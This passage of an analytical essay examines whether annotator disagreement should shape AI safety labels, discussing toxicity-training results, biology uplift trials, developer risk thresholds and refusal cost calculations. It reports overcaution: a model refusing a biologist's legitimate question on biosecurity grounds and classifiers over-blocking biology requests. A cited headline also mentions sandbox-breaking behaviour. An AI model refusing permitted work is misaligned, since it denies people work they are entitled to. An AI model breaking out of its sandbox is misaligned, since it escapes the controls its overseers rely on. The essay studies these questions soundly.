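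Oesterling and colleagues admit that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry. Suppose a policy tells a chatbot to encourage "a sense of brotherhood". The phrase is ambiguous, but clarifying it means deciding what brotherhood requires, and people with different values will want different clarifications. The same problem arises when a chatbot responds to a falsehood by changing the subject. A developer could add a line saying that deflection is a safe reply, and annotators would then agree more, but the developer would have overruled, without debate, the people who think a chatbot shouldn't let a falsehood stand.

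The scheme has no category for sincere false beliefs. An annotator who understands the task, reads a clear policy and shares everyone's values can still be wrong about what a reply would cause. Such mistakes will probably be classified as value pluralism, because Oesterling and colleagues look for it by comparing demographic groups, and groups can differ in what they know. In one of their examples, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which might pass for medical advice. Annotators with a college education called the reply unsafe, and those with no more than high school called it safe. The groups may have different values, but they may also have different beliefs about coughs, and at least one group may be mistaken. The flat-Earth conversation is less of a problem, since both age groups presumably knew the shape of the Earth and differed over how a chatbot should respond.

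Researchers could separate these cases by asking what annotators thought would happen to the person with the cough.

Oesterling and colleagues also propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that a model flags anything that any group considers unsafe. Their models can only learn reasons to call something unsafe, so adding rules would always make the combined policy stricter. A group that wanted frank answers about self-harm, perhaps because its members work in hospitals, would gain nothing.

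### Does keeping disagreement make a model less safe?

Critics of perspectivism may have the opposite worry, that a model trained on conflicting labels will learn to tolerate harm, but this didn't happen in the one direct experiment. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five of 1,761 prompt-reply pairs, so each pair had about three annotators. Participants used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that a reply was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful, threatening or an attack on a group.

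Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from before this training. The middle column is a rough estimate based on the numbers of ratings, items and disagreements.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Ratings left to train on | Change in toxicity |
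|---|---|---|
| Kept all of them | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Took the average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Picked one rating per item | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous items | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping raters' disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This compares a reduction of 0.242 with one of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't mean that the models ended up 53% less toxic. The difference of 0.084 is still worth having. It is also larger than the effect of choosing whose ratings to use, since models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

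The result supports strong perspectivism less than it appears to. Averaging leaves one label per item, so the model is never trained on conflicting labels, yet averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did hardly better than picking a rating at random. This is unsurprising, because three annotators choosing among five options may all answer differently. If they answer "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree", majority voting picks one of the three at random, while the average uses all three and comes out near "neutral". The benefit may therefore come mostly from using every annotator's rating, which a weak perspectivist would also do.

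The amount of data may also explain the results. Keeping all the ratings left about three times as many training examples as voting did, and very few items were unanimous. Quantity may explain much of the poor result for unanimous items, but not why averaging beat voting, since both left one label per item. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of training examples and more annotators per item.

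The experiment has other limits. The models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their developers had removed or left out the usual safeguards, so there was plenty of toxicity to reduce. A commercial chatbot that is already polite might gain much less. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched the judgments of two human experts 85% of the time, but on only 50 replies. It is also odd to measure the benefits of pluralism with a single judge. The experiment shows that keeping people's differing ratings made the models less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard, but if people reasonably disagree about what is toxic, others may have a different standard.

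Even so, the experiment is good evidence against the general fear. Annotators who disagreed about toxicity mostly weren't asking for toxic replies, and models trained on their ratings still learned to avoid such replies. The experiment is much less informative about harms that don't depend on tone. A polite reply can still explain how to hurt somebody, and Ali and colleagues didn't test for that.

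## Should annotators' perspectives decide what counts as dangerous assistance?

Even if the five annotators who split three to two on the answer about a poison are careful, honest and typical of the public, there are three arguments against letting their votes decide whether the answer gives dangerous assistance. First, whether it would help somebody poison a person is an empirical question. Second, the possible victim isn't among the annotators and hasn't agreed to the risk. Third, mistakenly giving dangerous help is far worse than mistakenly refusing a harmless request. Only the first argument concerns a plain fact, and even there the measurements are not fully decisive.

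### Measuring uplift

An answer is dangerous assistance only if it helps someone do something they couldn't have done, or done as easily, without it. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 without their usual safety classifiers (filters that block risky exchanges).

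In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Few experts had expected this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that OpenAI's model o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including some superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to forecast the trial's results.

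| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 (including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although a developer would probably want them as annotators for answers about viruses. The groups were small, so this may not hold in general. But it illustrates why it is better to settle a question about uplift by experiment, when one is possible, than by polling experts.

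The experiment doesn't show that AI made no difference. The two groups' totals differ by a single person, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and they estimated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The choice of endpoint also matters a lot, since people with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

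The result is also becoming outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as having passed a planning step that needs no manual skill. Only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 finished the task. This puts the success rate for the hands-on part at 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original figures. Some participants who failed had therefore followed bad advice, although nobody can know how many would have failed anyway. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but no later laboratory trial seems to have tested whether novices now do better.

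Other studies reach different results because they measure different things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems they could solve at a computer, but the study tested only 57 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It cites one study in which AI without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the replies. How much uplift AI gives is a factual question, but the answer depends on the model, the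 task and the kind of user.

None of these studies can supply a gold label for the poison answer, because they measure what people gain from a chatbot over hours or weeks, while an annotator has to judge one reply. Uplift is also not the same as harm. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new trial with a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because few people who gained the skill would use it to start an outbreak.

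### How a developer decides that a threshold is reached

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, places the model above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion.

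A better trial could measure how much a model helps, but not whether the help is meaningful. Two people could agree that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed and still disagree about whether that counts as meaningful help, just as they could agree on the risk of waiting with a new symptom and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

The evidence on CB-2 also consists largely of human judgments. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's case depends mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance in exercises with experts and non-experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes similar evidence from the next version's system card. Graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have completed their task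 within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

This is a fair complaint. If a developer doesn't say in advance what result would cross the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it adjusted the threshold to fit the model. Participants' own estimates of how much AI helps them are also weak evidence. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more confident over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less confident that it did.

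Still, a developer has to use judgments like these until better measurements exist, and an expert who disagrees with the rest may have noticed a capability that the others missed.

### People outside the conversation

A patient who reads that a symptom can wait may decide whether to take the chance, but someone poisoned with a chatbot's help has no such choice and gains nothing from its answer. An annotator's high tolerance for risk doesn't justify the risk to the person who bears it, even if, on a relativist account, "This risk is acceptable" might be true from that annotator's standpoint.

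This seems right, but it doesn't show that there is one correct level of risk. Societies often impose risks on strangers, for example by letting cars pass a school at 50 km/h, and they set the limits through elections and legislatures. People who lose such a vote can usually accept the result because they had a say. Nobody elected the annotators, and the victims may live in a country where the developer hired no one. So the argument counts against letting annotators set the limit, but not against letting people set it through a fairer process. Recruiting annotators from more countries would make them more representative, but it wouldn't give them authority over anyone else's safety.

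Refusals can also hurt people outside the conversation, such as patients who might benefit from research. A researcher's post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a molecular biologist's question about a method for analysing patients' samples. The harm here was probably small, because every other model the researchers tried answered within half an hour. But a refusal also protects people less when users can easily get the same answer from another model.

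### When one mistake is much worse than the other

The formula that explained why people hesitate to report a dress-code violation also gives a threshold for refusing a request. If wrongly helping is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing, refusing is better when the probability that answering would be dangerous is above 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. A chatbot should therefore refuse a request even if the answer would be harmless 98 times out of 100. Even if most annotators are right that the answer about the poison is probably harmless, giving it could still be a mistake.

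The probability is a factual matter. It depends on how often people who ask such a question mean harm, and on whether the answer would change what they can do. Developers have to estimate this for real users. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic describes blocking scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". By saying "could", the company admits that even a developer with access to the conversations may not be sure.

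The costs are value judgments, and they make a large difference. The last column of the table is for the case where everyone agrees on a probability of 1 in 200.

| Cost of wrongful help, if wrongful refusal costs 1 | Refuse above | Decision at 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Answer |
| 100 | 0.99% | Answer |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | Refuse |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Refuse |

Two annotators who rate the harm at 100 and at 1,000 will give this item different labels, though neither has made a factual error. When the possible harm is great enough, such differences no longer change the label. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, one annotator might rate the harm at 100,000 and another at ten million, and both would refuse at a probability of 1 in 200. The case for a fixed answer is very strong here, and it doesn't require annotators to agree on values first.

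The argument is weaker for ordinary requests, because harmless users may greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that 10,000 people ask the same question and 5 of them are dangerous. If answering a dangerous user does 100 units of harm and refusing a harmless one does 1 unit, answering everyone does 500 units of harm and refusing everyone does 9,995. Kazeev and Phan make refusal the fallback when no answer satisfies their floor, but a developer who refused whenever somebody could imagine a misuse would do many small harms that add up to a large one.

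### Why one flag isn't enough

If missing a dangerous answer is so costly, it may seem that a single "unsafe" label should be enough to block it. The proposal by Oesterling and colleagues to flag whatever any group considers unsafe has this form. But annotators sometimes flag harmless answers by mistake. If each does so 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten annotators flags a harmless answer is

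1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With twenty annotators, the chance that at least one flags a harmless request is 64%. A developer who followed the perspectivists' advice to hire more annotators and blocked everything any of them flagged would refuse most harmless requests.

How many flags are enough also depends on how common dangerous answers are and how often annotators spot them. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous and each annotator flags 40% of the dangerous ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that an answer is dangerous once ten annotators have judged it.

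| Flags out of ten | Chance that the answer is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 21% |

Before anyone judges the answer, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.1%. If only one annotator flags it, that chance falls, because a dangerous answer would usually get about four flags. If the threshold for refusing is a 1/101 chance of danger, three flags are enough to refuse. This rule catches 83% of dangerous answers and blocks about 1% of harmless ones. Requiring a majority, or six flags, would catch only 17% of dangerous answers.

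The calculation assumes that the annotators are equally good at spotting danger and make their mistakes independently. Suppose one of the ten is a toxicologist, who flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of harmless ones, and the other nine can't tell the difference. Her flag then raises the chance that an answer is dangerous from 0.1% to about 8%, however the others label it. If only one annotator flags an answer, the soft label is 0.1 whether the flag comes from her or from a careless annotator. Anyone who wants to use dissent to prevent harm needs to know who dissented and, preferably, why.

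### Written rules

Developers can't collect ten labels for every answer a chatbot gives, so they write rules. Oesterling and colleagues list safety policies, constitutions and model specs among the documents that define harmful outputs. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples. Annotators can apply such a document when they label data. A developer can also give a classifier the policy's text with each request, and then change the policy without collecting new labels.

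If a rule defines dangerous assistance, a label is correct relative to that rule, as with any prescriptive guidelines. People who think the rule is foolish can still agree on what it forbids, so this isn't the relativism that worries critics.

A rule can also treat users differently without making the truth depend on anybody's standpoint. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. In the public version, Fable, classifiers block most biology research tasks and a different model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for access to the other version, Mythos, which has looser limits. The same question about a virus may therefore be forbidden for one user and permitted for another. That makes sense if vetted users are less likely to cause harm, and whether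 they are doesn't depend on who labels the question.

The rule may still be a bad one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Biology blocks then fell by about another 40% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, many of the requests that 5.1 blocked were harmless, and the biologists who complained about refusals had a point.

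Error rates may not reveal that a rule is too broad. Anthropic describes false positives from the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that standard, a refusal is a mistake only if the rule didn't call for it. A rule against all biology questions would produce no false positives on biology, even if it blocked many students and doctors. Finding out whether a rule is too broad requires comparing it with its purpose, which annotators who merely apply the rule can't do.

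At present the developer mostly justifies its own rules, and it isn't a neutral judge of the trade-offs. Refusals lose it customers, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an outbreak. It can also move its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. There may be good reasons for the update, but in principle such a change could reverse a verdict about an unchanged model. Evidence from independent trials would help with the factual part of the justification. For the trade-offs, Gabriel's suggestion of principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse seems more promising than a company's decision or a poll of its annotators.

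Annotators' dissent is most useful for finding flaws in a rule. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that doesn't make clear whether someone may quote such language to teach. Annotators who apply the policy will disagree about a teacher's request, and the policy's writers can then decide what they meant. Such gaps are probably most common among the moderately to fairly harmful prompts, where Li and colleagues found the widest spread of ratings.

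Annotators sometimes disagree with the rule itself. An annotator may see that the rule permits the answer about the poison and still think the answer dangerous, perhaps because she knows how little else a poisoner would need. If the form has only one box, she must either misreport what the rule permits or leave out her objection. A second box, for whether the rule gives the right result in this case, would let her record both judgments. Developers could train the model on the first judgment and send the second to the people who write the rules, along with her reasons.

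Until those people decide, the chatbot still has to answer or refuse. If an answer might help to kill thousands of people, the chatbot should refuse in the meantime, because wrongly answering would do more harm than wrongly refusing. The reverse may be true for a chemistry question that standard textbooks cover and that students will probably be examined on.
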